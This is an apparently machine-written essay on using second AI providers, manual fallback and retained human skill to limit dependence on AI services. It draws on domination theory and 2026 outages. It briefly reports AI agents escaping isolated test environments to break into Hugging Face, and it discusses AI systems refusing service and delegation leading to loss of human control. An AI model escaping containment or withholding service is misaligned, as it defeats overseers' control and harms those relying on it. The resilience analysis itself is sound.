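# Redundancy, Manual Fallback and Human Skill as Safeguards Against Domination by AI

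## What it means to depend on an AI that could stop serving

Redundancy, manual fallback and human skill can keep essential work going when an AI system stops. Engineers have long relied on them with other machines. Power grids keep spare generating capacity, pilots practise flying with the autopilot off, and hospitals keep paper forms for when the computers fail. With AI, these measures also have a political use. A hospital, ministry or country that cannot do without an AI system has a reason to please whoever could take it away, even while the service runs perfectly. A spare system or a practised workforce weakens that reason, because the user could keep working without the original system.

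A withdrawal is any event in which an AI service stops for its user, whether because of a breakdown, a supplier's decision, a government's order or a refusal by the system itself. Users have already experienced outages and cut-offs, but a withdrawal can matter even if it never happens. Political philosophers use "domination" to describe living under a power that could interfere with people's choices without being answerable to them, and they have debated at length whether such a power counts as domination when nobody uses it.

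### A power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop the modern theory of domination, starts from ancient Rome. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, he explained the Roman idea that having a "boss", in Latin a *dominus*, made a person unfree, however gentle the boss was. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), an article that applies the theory to AI, quotes Pettit's more exact definition of 1996. On that definition, one party dominates another so far as it is able to meddle "with impunity and at will" in some of the choices open to the other. One party can therefore dominate another without ever interfering. The condition "with impunity and at will" excludes officials who must answer for what they do. Because the definition concerns only certain choices, domination may be limited to one part of a person's life or an organisation's work.

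The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes an everyday case, an employee whose boss can fire at will. The boss has never threatened this employee but has fired others, so the employee does whatever the boss asks. Nobody has interfered with the employee, who therefore has no complaint on the older liberal view, made famous by Isaiah Berlin, that people are free so far as others leave them alone. Pettit holds that the employee can object to the arrangement itself. Frank Lovett, another leading theorist of domination, likewise treats the boss's power to fire at will as part of the relationship's structure, and its use on a given day as one of the relationship's outcomes.

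A hospital that depends on an AI company can be in the same position as an employee who depends on a boss. Even if the company is courteous and has never mentioned ending the service, the hospital's managers may think twice before publishing an unflattering evaluation of the product or refusing a new clause about patient data. The company may not even know that they hesitate.

The philosophers Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued that there is nothing new in this, and that "non-domination" is an obscure name for security against interference. On their view, a hospital whose supplier is almost certain never to withdraw is almost entirely free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives Pettit's reply, which is that the risk of interference can fall either because the master becomes kinder or because he loses some of his power. A slave who learns to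 read his master's moods suffers fewer beatings each year, but few people would say that he is becoming freer. The dispute hardly matters to a manager planning for outages, since an outage does the same damage on either theory. It matters when the supplier is very trustworthy, because Pettit's critics would then see little reason to pay for an alternative, while Pettit would see as much reason as before.

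Another objection is that domination would be everywhere under this theory, since any strong neighbour could knock down a weaker one. Marilyn Friedman has proposed counting only actual or attempted interference as domination. Defenders of the theory answer that a capacity to interfere matters when its holder could use it without penalty, whereas the neighbour would go to prison. This answer does not exempt AI companies, because a company that ends a service within its own terms commits no offence and may lose only that customer's fees.

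Domination can be reduced by placing an outside check on the powerful party or by making the weaker party less dependent. According to Lovett, a promise of good behaviour would not help, because self-restraint by the powerful does not reduce domination at all. Pettit illustrates an outside check with a woman, Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now frustrate her wishes, but he answers to her for it, so his power over her is not arbitrary. Second providers, manual procedures and skilled people are ways to reduce dependence.

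### The cost of leaving

Lovett measures dependence by how burdensome it would be to leave a relationship. *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Blunt, 2015) draws four conditions for domination from Lovett's and Pettit's work: the two parties' actions affect each other, their power is unequal, the weaker party is dependent, and the weaker party has no means to check the stronger. The weaker party is dependent if leaving would be unreasonably burdensome, even if it is possible. An employee who could move to an equally good job next week has a boss, but is probably not dependent enough to be dominated. This measure therefore does much to limit which relationships count as domination, and it allows for degrees of dependence.

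Lovett has since dropped one of these conditions, the requirement of unequal power, after Andreas Schmidt objected that two equally matched gunslingers can each kill the other at will. An AI company that earns half its income from one government could have this kind of mutual relation with it, but most customers have no such power over the company. Adam Smith remarked in *The Wealth of Nations* that a tradesman who lives off a thousand customers is not absolutely dependent on any one of them. The AI company is in the tradesman's position, while a hospital that has bought from a single supplier depends on that supplier.

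An alternative that exists on paper does little to lower the cost of leaving. A real exit is an alternative that the user can reach in bearable time and at a bearable loss, and three quantities decide whether a user has one:

- the time it takes to reach the alternative;
- the loss while waiting for it;
- the lasting loss afterwards, if the alternative is worse than what it replaces.

A long delay or a large loss of capacity can by itself make an exit from an AI system inadequate. An excellent replacement that arrives in two months does not help a patient with a suspected stroke. A method that staff can start within the hour, but that never handles more than a fifth of the work, is an adequate exit for some purposes only. The organisation decides how much delay and lost capacity it can bear, and that limit is its tolerance.

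An invented example shows how much the three quantities can differ between users of the same service. In it, two hospital groups each read 1,000 scans a day with the same AI, which then stops for 90 days. Without it, each group's radiologists can read 200 scans a day if they drop their other duties, leaving 800 late. Each late scan costs $30 in overtime and repeated appointments, so each group loses $24,000 a day. The prepared group has a contract with a second provider and has already connected and tested its system, so it can switch in one day. The unprepared group needs 60 days to choose, buy, connect and test a replacement. Both end up with the same second system, which is slightly less accurate and costs $1,500 a day in extra checking.

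| | Prepared group | Unprepared group |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the alternative | 1 day | 60 days |
| Loss while waiting | 1 × $24,000 = $24,000 | 60 × $24,000 = $1,440,000 |
| Lasting loss for the remaining days | 89 × $1,500 = $133,500 | 30 × $1,500 = $45,000 |
| Total | $157,500 | $1,485,000 |

The unprepared group loses more than nine times as much, and nearly all of the difference comes from the wait. A longer stop would add $1,500 a day to both totals and leave the gap at $1,327,500. If both groups can tolerate two days of reduced service, only the prepared one has a real exit. The table leaves out what that group pays to keep the second system ready in years when nothing goes wrong.

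Suppose the AI never stops, but the supplier demands an extra $500,000 from each group and threatens a 90-day stop if it refuses. The prepared group can refuse, because a stop would cost it less than a third of that sum. The unprepared group is better off paying. Neither group loses a day of service, but the supplier can still charge the unprepared group for its dependence. The supplier would have the same power even if it never made the demand.

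An outside check, such as a contract that a court would enforce, would also reduce the loss in this example. If the contract required the supplier to give 60 days' notice, the unprepared group could choose and test a replacement while the old system still ran. Its loss would fall to $135,000, the cost of 90 days of extra checking. But the contract binds only the supplier. A fire in a data centre could stop the service without notice, and a government may stop it before the 60 days are over.

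### Who could stop the service

Roman writers distinguished *dominium*, the power of one private party over another, from *imperium*, the power of the state. An AI service can put its user under both. The company holds private power because it can raise the price, change the terms, retire a model or close an account. Hamilton argues that such companies are hard to hold to account because they work across borders and change their products faster than states can regulate them. His cases are advertising and social media, where the worry is influence over users, but the same lack of accountability would apply to a company that cut its users off.

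The state that governs the company holds a separate power over users, because it may order the company to stop serving some class of customers even against the company's wishes. Citizens of that state can vote, sue and protest, and on Pettit's democratic account a government that its people control in this way does not dominate them. A hospital abroad has none of these means of control. It resembles the colony in the republican literature that an empire governs lightly, out of indifference, but could govern as harshly as it liked. The same order may therefore be an ordinary act of government for domestic users and an exercise of uncontrolled power over foreign ones. Switching companies does not help the foreign user if the same government can command both.

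Theorists dispute whether the AI system can itself hold the power. On the standard republican view, only agents dominate, and an agent is something that acts on its own beliefs and desires. Hamilton reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate, though they grant that an algorithm may transmit the will of its makers. The power behind a system's refusal of a task would then belong to the people who trained it. Other theorists, such as Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan, think that social structures and norms can dominate without any single master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination mentions warehouse workers whose hours and jobs depend on an algorithm they cannot argue with. If future systems come to act on aims of their own, they could be masters even on the standard view, however kind they were, a possibility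 Robert Sparrow raises in his argument about friendly AI.

A plain breakdown, like a storm or a disease, does not dominate anyone, because it involves nobody's will. A user can be dangerously exposed to breakdowns without being dominated, and can be under considerable domination even when the service is perfectly reliable. Difficulty in leaving the service contributes to both problems, so a safeguard against outages may also protect the user against the supplier.

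### The right to take the work back

So far the danger has been that somebody else ends the service, but a user may also want to end it and be unable to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) discusses this case in explaining why an off switch may not suffice. An organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down, yet be unable to do so because it has no workable way of carrying on without it. The paper therefore distinguishes a nominal right to withdraw delegation, meaning the right to take the work back, from delegation that is "reversible in practice".

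An organisation can keep the formal right to stop using an AI system long after it has lost the practical ability to do so. A manager hands one task to the system because it does the task better, then hands over another for equally sensible reasons. Meanwhile the people who used to do the work move on, and the budget for their training goes elsewhere, though no one has decided to make the arrangement permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki describe such accumulated delegation as a possible route to a loss of human control. They add that this loss is not inevitable, because independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested changeover procedures all make interruption less disruptive. Their conceptual paper lists six factors that govern people's capacity to interrupt an AI process, including the dependence of important functions and the availability of independent fallback. It does not quantify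 these factors, so it does not show how many organisations have already lost the practical ability to stop.

Users lose more when they have to take work back from an AI urgently. A user who can choose when to leave can prepare the alternative first and bears only the lasting loss. If the system has begun to do harm and must be stopped immediately, there is no time to prepare. The unprepared group in the hospital example would then face the full 60 days, as if the supplier had cut it off, and its managers would be under heavy pressure to leave the faulty system running.

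### Three safeguards and their gaps

The three safeguards cover different kinds of withdrawal.

| Safeguard | Withdrawals it answers | Withdrawals it does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Second provider: another AI system, from another supplier or run on one's own machines, able to take over the work | A breakdown, decision or refusal that affects one supplier or one system | A stop that reaches every provider at once |
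| Manual fallback: a prepared way for people to do the essential part of the work without AI | Any withdrawal, even of every AI system, up to the number of cases that people can handle | The work above that number, and tasks that people cannot do unaided |
| Retained competence: skill that people keep, by practice, in work that AI normally does | A long withdrawal, in which staff meet cases that the written procedures do not cover | A sudden loss of capacity, since skill adds no extra hands |

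Of the three safeguards, only a second provider can restore nearly all of the work, but it is useless if both systems stop together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event, such as the loss of a data centre that both providers rent or a government order that covers both, takes out the main system and its backup. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a fallback must be independent to count as one. They also point out that more copies of a system, which look like redundancy, can make a harmful process harder to stop.

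Adding an independent second provider does not end an organisation's dependence on AI providers as a group. Nineteenth-century labour reformers complained that workers could choose an employer but could not choose to have none, because other people owned the land and the tools. Similarly, a hospital with five AI suppliers and no staff who can read a scan can leave one supplier only by moving to another. To do without all of them, it needs people who can do the work, and manual procedures that let them start on the first morning without AI.

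How well the hospital can manage without the AI depends on how many scans its staff can read and which they read first. The radiologists in the example can read 200 scans a day, a fifth of the load. If those 200 are the suspected strokes and the injuries from the emergency department, losing the AI will hardly affect the patients in most danger. If the staff read scans in order of arrival, four in five urgent cases will wait with the rest.

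## Listing the services that cannot stop and setting a limit for each

The hospital group in the example has not yet decided which scans its radiologists would read first without the AI, or how long the other scans could wait. It has to decide both before buying a second system or writing a manual procedure. The group names the services that cannot stop, traces what each one depends on, and then sets a limit on how much disruption to each service it will tolerate. Engineers and regulators in other fields have already developed methods for this.

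### Naming the essential services

Government agencies have recently written guidance for operators who may have to work without outside suppliers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify*, of October 2025, is for companies that run critical infrastructure (CI). CISA, the American cyber security agency, launched its own CI Fortify in May 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict*, the programme assumes that in a conflict the internet, vendors and other outside providers may become unreliable while hackers still have access to the operator's network. On 28 July 2026 CISA (2026) announced joint advice, written with the Australian agency, the FBI and other partners, on how to isolate vital systems and keep them running.

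The agencies are worried about hostile states, which break into these networks to spy or prepare sabotage. Their advice concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. A hospital's scan-reading AI is a different kind of system, but the hospital also has to plan how to keep an essential service going when it can't reach its vendors.

The Australian agency starts with critical services, then turns to the systems they depend on. It defines critical services as those that Australians need to survive, or that support national security and economic stability. Vital systems are those a critical service cannot continue without, and operators have to identify them service by service. In the joint advice, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) asks for the minimum set of systems and networks that can deliver the service.

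This order matters for AI because one system often does both essential and trivial work. Suppose the hospital group's AI drafts scan reports, writes appointment letters and answers questions about bills. If the managers put "the AI" on their list, they will need a replacement for all three tasks, but if they list "reading scans", the letters and billing questions can wait. They can narrow the list further to urgent scans, which make up only 200 of the 1,000 daily scans.

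The joint advice also advises operators to identify their critical customers, such as military bases and emergency services, and set a delivery target based on those customers' needs. A power company might set its target in megawatts, and a water company in gallons a day. The hospital's critical customers are the emergency department and the stroke team, and its target is 200 urgent reports a day. The Australian agency accepts that less critical services may suffer in the short term while the operator protects the critical ones.

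The list goes out of date as an organisation hands more tasks to its AI. For example, letter-writing would become essential if the hospital let its clerks go and patients began to miss urgent appointments when no letter came. The agencies advise updating the record whenever the operator changes a system.

### Tracing what each service depends on

Reading a scan with AI depends on several connected systems. The scanner sends its images to an archive, and a connection carries them to the supplier's model, which runs in a cloud company's data centre. A radiologist logs in, checks the model's draft report and signs it, and another connection files the report in the patient's record. The service stops if any of these parts fails, and the hospital's contract with the AI company may cover only one of them.

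The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists many connections that operators tend to share between vital and ordinary systems. They include vendors' remote access, cloud services, storage, backups, the services that check who is signing in, the digital certificates that identify machines to one another, and the clocks that synchronise them. For each connection, the operator records who owns it, which outside company provides it and what passes through it. The operator also records how quickly the connection must be restored after a failure and how much recent data loss is tolerable.

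If the list leaves out a supporting system, equipment that works perfectly can still stop. In 2021 hackers broke into the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites the case to show how closely office systems and the systems that run equipment depend on each other.

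A more recent example is the failure on 12 and 13 November 2026 of Microsoft 365, the office software that includes Outlook email, Teams chat and meetings, and the AI assistant Copilot. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a defect in the gateway servers that handle incoming traffic for Exchange Online, the company's email and calendar service. The report names fourteen affected services, including Copilot, security tools and a printing service that few customers would have expected an email gateway fault to affect.

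Microsoft had introduced the defect months earlier, in a July software fix, and its own tests had missed it. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said the fault was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while the company's load tests had tended to use weaker machines.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that early on 12 November a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams switch automatically to a gateway it shared with Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service at the time. About fifteen hours later, as North American traffic reached its daily peak, the extra load exposed the defect and servers began to freeze. Microsoft's systems redirected the traffic to the servers that still worked, which then froze as well. More than 80% of the gateway's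 servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

Lamanna described Microsoft's two "independent and heterogeneous" gateways, designed so that services could move from one to the other. The move by Teams was a routine use of that design, but it put the load of two services on one gateway. When an organisation traces its dependencies, it should therefore record what each component carries on a normal day and what it would have to carry if another failed.

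The failure also affected AI services that Microsoft does not run. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported problems with the connectors their assistants use to read a customer's Microsoft mail and calendar. The models still worked, but the assistants lost access to the customer's data. A customer who had listed only "the AI company" as a dependency would have missed the dependency on Microsoft.

The Microsoft outage also disrupted public bodies. Outlook India's *The Microsoft Outage Exposed How Fragile The Connected Workplace Can Be* reported that Japan's finance ministry could not receive email and that the country's nuclear regulator warned of possible problems with emergency notifications. In Britain, the Isle of Wight NHS Trust had trouble with staff email and administrative systems, but its emergency services and patient care continued. Some police forces had trouble with email and online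 crime reporting, and the National Police Chiefs' Council advised people with urgent concerns to telephone. These organisations coped reasonably well because their most urgent work did not depend on email or could move to the telephone.

An organisation may also need the failed system to repair it. Microsoft's engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in eleven Teams chats during the outage, although most Teams chat kept working. The company's public status page also went offline briefly, according to Business Today's *Microsoft 365 disruption hits 74 countries; Outlook, Teams and Copilot knocked offline*. The joint advice recommends that operators keep a paper copy of the plan in a secure place and periodically disconnect all their vital systems in the same test, because testing only one or a few may not reveal every dependency.

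### Setting a tolerance

British financial regulators have developed a clear method for deciding how much disruption is too much. The Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise banks and insurers, require each firm to set an "impact tolerance" for every important service it provides. This is the most disruption the firm could accept. It must be stated as a length of time, and the firm may add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. The rules took effect in March 2022, and firms had until March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their limits.

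This method suits AI for two reasons. A firm has to assume that the disruption has already happened, whatever the cause, so it can't justify a generous limit by saying that the supplier is reliable. The limit also applies to the whole service, whereas IT departments often set a target time for repairing a particular system. A bank can therefore stay within its impact tolerance by any means that gets payments through, even if the broken system stays broken.

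The limit should be based on the harm that customers would suffer, but managers have a reason to set a lax one, since it lets them report that everything is in order without spending money on the backup a strict limit would require. British regulators try to counter this by making a firm's board approve the limits, which supervisors can then challenge. A hospital that sets its own limit for an AI service may have no such supervisor, so its doctors should have a say in it.

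On a normal day, each of the ten radiologists at the hospital group in the example checks and signs 100 reports that the AI has drafted, which covers all 1,000 scans. Without the AI, each can read 20 scans a day, or 200 in total. The group's doctors set a tolerance with two parts: no urgent scan may wait more than a day, and the backlog of unread scans may never exceed 3,000.

If the AI stops, the radiologists have just enough capacity to read the day's 200 urgent scans. The other 800 join the backlog each day, which reaches 2,400 after three days and 3,200 after four, above the limit of 3,000. The group has three full days to restore the service, with the old system or another one. If it needed 60 days to find a replacement, as the unprepared group did, the backlog would reach 48,000, sixteen times the limit.

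The group would still be vulnerable after the AI came back. Ten radiologists each signing 100 reports a day would only keep pace with the 1,000 new scans, so the backlog would not shrink. If each signed ten more a day in overtime, they would need 24 days to clear the 2,400 scans left by a three-day stop. If a second stop began halfway through that period, the backlog would start at 1,200 and exceed the limit on the third day instead of the fourth.

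Suppliers usually describe reliability as a percentage of the year, but customers can learn little from that figure about whether they can stay within a tolerance like this. The Microsoft outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). A service that failed once a year for that long would be available 99.73% of the time, and so would one that failed 143 times for ten minutes each. The hospital would have about 800 late scans after the single long failure but would hardly notice the short ones. Short failures could be worse for other services, such as a system that handled emergency calls, which might survive one long failure with a prepared replacement but suffer badly from 143 sudden interruptions.

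### Losing one component at a time

Power engineers use the N-1 rule, which requires a network of N components to keep working within its limits after losing any one of them. Suppose three lines run into a city and each can carry 1,000 megawatts. Operators who follow the rule send no more than 2,000 megawatts through them, so that if one line fails, the other two can carry everything. If a line fails when the flow is 2,000 megawatts, the other two are full and the network can't withstand another failure. The operators then have to reduce the flow to 1,000 megawatts, for example by starting generators inside the city.

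The hospital can test its list of dependencies the same way, removing one entry at a time and working out which part of the tolerance fails first. For the table, suppose that if the sign-in service failed, the radiologists could read only 40 scans a day, on the screens attached to the scanners.

| What the hospital loses | Scans read per day | First limit broken |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model, the cloud that runs it, or the link that carries images to it | 200 | Backlog passes 3,000 on day 4 |
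| The hospital's own sign-in service | 40 | Urgent scans wait more than a day from day 2 |
| Five of the ten radiologists, with the AI still working | 500 | Backlog passes 3,000 on day 7 |

The sign-in service turns out to be a greater danger than the AI, and a second AI provider would not help if staff used the same service to sign in to both systems. The group should therefore deal with the sign-in service first, perhaps by setting up a few accounts that work without it.

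A weakness of the rule is that several small problems may combine to cause trouble. Microsoft said that the missing 14% of capacity would not have caused an outage by itself, and that the maintenance, Teams traffic and daily peak together were within normal operating limits. They brought the service down only because of a defect that nobody knew about. (The company's preliminary account attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, while the final report attributed it to planned maintenance.) Checking one component at a time would probably have missed the danger. Grid planners therefore also study selected pairs of failures, and the hospital could do the same with the pairs most likely to occur together, such as the loss of the AI during a winter flu epidemic. With two radiologists ill, the other eight could read only 160 scans a day by hand, which is fewer than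 the number of urgent scans.

### What could stop an AI service

The cause of a withdrawal affects how much warning the user gets and how long the withdrawal is likely to last. Breakdowns usually come without warning and end within hours or days. The November failure was the third major disruption of Microsoft 365 in 2026, according to Business Today. One in January lasted several hours. Another in August, after a faulty code update, took several days to resolve fully, and may have tested even organisations that could tolerate three days without the service.

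Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reported that Microsoft plans to divide its gateway capacity into separate parts and change how Teams traffic behaves in a failure. Microsoft also aims to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour. Its record is a reason not to plan on that figure. In November, the normal tools could not quickly undo a change made months earlier, and servers that engineers brought back froze again under the waiting traffic.

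A supplier will often have to give notice before ending a customer's access. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop providing its models to Cursor, a popular programming tool that SpaceX had just bought. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shut-off date and said this was the longest notice its contract provided for. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use, since other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken their contracts. Cursor would receive no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

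The cut-off never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reported that OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November without setting a new cut-off date, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds stronger protections on how customers may use the models and their output. OpenAI has not explained why it reversed its decision.

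Cursor seems to have been in a good position to wait. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI served only 5% of its customers, and that a founder of Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Anthropic's models in Cursor. Truell had an obvious reason to reassure customers, but if his figure is right, Cursor could do without OpenAI for most of its business.

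The 76 days between OpenAI's notice and the proposed cut-off would have been enough for the unprepared hospital group, which needs 60 to switch. But it would have had to start within about two weeks, and a manager who expected the supplier to relent might well have waited. A customer can look up its notice period when it signs the contract and compare that with the time it would need to switch. If the notice is shorter, the customer has to close the gap in advance.

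Suppliers may also stop a service because they have found a danger in it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a pause on training, testing and tool use (operating other software) for its most capable models. It had already slowed development of Astra, its most advanced model, after its AI agents escaped from supposedly isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform. A safety pause is harder to plan for than a contract dispute because it may start the day somebody finds the problem and last until somebody fixes it. It may also remove only some of the system's abilities. If the hospital's supplier paused tool use, the AI might still draft reports but be unable to file them in patients' records, and staff would have to copy each one across by hand.

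A government can also order a stop, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it removed Anthropic's Claude from its own work. Foreign users can rarely predict such an order.

There appears to be no documented case of an AI system itself withholding a service that people depended on. Models often decline individual requests, but mostly because their makers trained them to or added filters. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI tooling caused the November outage. An organisation can plan for an AI system's refusal with little extra effort, because the hospital's radiologists, for example, would do the same work whatever had stopped the AI. The main difference from other failures is that a second copy of the same model might also refuse.

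The user may also disconnect the service on purpose. Under the Australian guidance, operators should be able to cut their vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services. Under the American programme, the period is weeks or even months. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that automated processes that cross the boundary will mostly have to continue by hand. An operator that disconnected in this way would lose, on the same day, every AI that ran in somebody else's data centre.

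Running a model inside the isolated network would avoid that loss, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that isolated systems miss security updates and that staff may bring in malware on the portable drives they use to move data. It also expects operators to compete for the same vendors, engineers and supplies in a crisis, so a hospital could not count on hiring help after the emergency had begun. The agency accepts that some organisations cannot isolate themselves completely, because their core work depends on internet-facing services or widely scattered sites, and advises them to strengthen the boundaries around whatever must stay connected.

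A three-month AI outage would be far harder for the hospital group to handle than any outage in 2026. Its radiologists could read the 200 urgent scans each day if no radiologist fell ill, but 72,000 other scans would pile up over the 90 days. Faster reading alone could not clear that backlog. The group would need an AI on its own machines, or it would have to decide which patients could safely go without a scan until the connection returned.

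## Choosing a second AI provider that will not fail with the first

With a second AI provider, the hospital group could keep reading all 1,000 scans a day while its main system was down, unless a common-cause failure stopped both. Two suppliers with different models may still rent the same data centre, answer to the same government, make the same mistakes or decline the same work. Reliability engineers have a short formula that shows how much even a little overlap of this kind reduces the benefit of a second provider.

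### The chance that both are down

Let q be the chance that an AI service is down at any given moment. If two services fail independently, the chance that both are down is q × q. With q at 1%, each service is down for about 88 hours a year, but both are down only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

Common-cause failures spoil this calculation. Engineers write β (beta) for the share of a system's failures whose cause also stops the other system. Both systems are down when a common cause is at work, which has probability βq. They are also down when two separate failures happen to overlap. Each system has a separate failure with probability (1 − β)q, so the overlap has probability (1 − β)²q². Adding the two gives:

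P(both down) = (1 − β)²q² + βq

The sum counts some rare moments twice, but this makes little difference while q is small. With q at 1% and β at 10%, separate failures that happen to overlap contribute 0.0081%, and common causes contribute 0.1%. The total is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times what it would be if the systems failed independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both are down | Hours a year |
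|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 30% | 0.30% | 26.7 |
| 100% | 1% | 87.6 |

At a β of 10%, common causes account for more than nine-tenths of the time both systems are down. Better suppliers that halved q would therefore cut joint downtime by only about half, compared with three-quarters if the two systems were independent. A third supplier exposed to the same common causes would save the hospital just 42 minutes of downtime a year. The group would do better to spend its money on finding and removing what its two suppliers share.

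An organisation can only guess at β for a pair of AI suppliers, because joint failures are rare and suppliers reveal little about their causes. The result, like any yearly percentage, also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. Nine and a half hours of joint downtime scattered over a year would do the hospital group no harm, but a government order that stopped both suppliers for 90 days would exceed every limit it has set.

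It therefore makes sense to estimate β separately for each kind of withdrawal. Two suppliers in the same country that use different data centres may have a β near zero for fires and a β of 1 for an order that covers every AI company in that country. When β is 1, the formula reduces to q and the second supplier adds no protection.

### Shared infrastructure

AI companies often run their services on data centres, networks and software owned by others, and customers may not know who owns them. BTW Media described an OpenAI incident that affected twelve components of its API (the interface customers' software uses to access the models), along with parts of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI said it was working on a fix with a "downstream infrastructure provider" but did not name it, so a customer choosing a backup would not have known which provider to avoid.

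Customers can also create a shared dependency themselves by reaching both providers through one intermediary. Resellers such as OpenRouter offer many companies' models through a single connection. This makes it easy to switch models, but a customer who relies on it loses access to them all if the reseller goes down.

On 3 September 2026, three of the largest AI suppliers had trouble on the same morning. Anthropic reported a high rate of errors on several Claude models. The Grok models went down at SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which some reports still call xAI. OpenAI had trouble with ChatGPT and Codex. The table gives times in UTC, seven hours ahead of San Francisco.

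| Company | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue", not described further |
| SpaceXAI | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| OpenAI | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from OpenAI's first errors to Anthropic's recovery. The overlap is 34 minutes if it ends when OpenAI corrected the routing error. Xinhua (2026), in *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*, reported that OpenAI later recorded another period of errors, but did not say whether the two periods were connected.

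Some customers lost their main system and their backup at the same time. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a notice from Duke University's IT office, recorded problems with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's services that day. The hospital group would have coped easily, because only about 65 scans arrive in 93 minutes. An emergency call centre that used OpenAI as its backup for Claude might have had no AI.

The Memphis site is the best-supported common cause, but the evidence is incomplete. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that rent computing power from it, but did not name them. One such company is Anthropic, which in May rented all the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Claude and Grok also failed within minutes of each other. But Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes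 for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not said whether its own problems were related.

"Memphis" may also refer to more than one building. Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 after it had trouble linking the site with two others more than ten miles away, and that Grok now uses the newer Colossus 2 and 3. If that was still the case in September, Claude and Grok ran at different sites, and a single fault would have had to affect both sites to stop both services, perhaps through a shared power supply or network. Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing one site would not necessarily have stopped all of Claude.

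There is less reason to connect OpenAI's failure with the other two. It began 80 minutes after Anthropic's, and OpenAI gave its own explanation. Some people on social media suggested that Claude and Grok users had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. Redirected traffic did overload Microsoft's gateways in November, but nobody has published evidence that it happened to OpenAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their cloud services, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were running normally. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that users also complained about Google's Gemini, but that Google had not acknowledged an incident.

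The chance that three separate failures would fall on the same day by coincidence depends on how often each company fails. If each had a serious outage on ten days a year, scattered at random, all three would fail on the same day about once in 133 years. If each had trouble on thirty days a year, it would happen about once in five years. Failures are also more likely on busy weekday mornings, when demand is highest and engineers are making changes, so coincidences should happen more often than these estimates suggest. The events of that morning are therefore weak evidence of a common cause, and the Memphis lease is a better reason to suspect one.

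A customer choosing two AI providers can ask each one which data centres and outside networks its service needs, and require notice when the answer changes. It can also ask for reserved capacity, because a second provider that is working may still turn the customer away if thousands of others switch to it in the same hour.

### Shared owners and governments

Anthropic competes with SpaceXAI and rents computing power from it. If a hospital chose Grok as its backup for Claude, SpaceX could withdraw the backup and reduce the capacity of the main system with a single decision. The hospital might not learn of this risk from its contracts, because the one with Anthropic would not mention who supplies the computing power.

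Ownership can also change after a customer has signed a contract. Cursor's dispute with OpenAI began only because SpaceX had bought Cursor. A customer with two independent suppliers should therefore recheck their independence whenever either gets a new owner, and might ask for the right to end its contract early if one buys the other.

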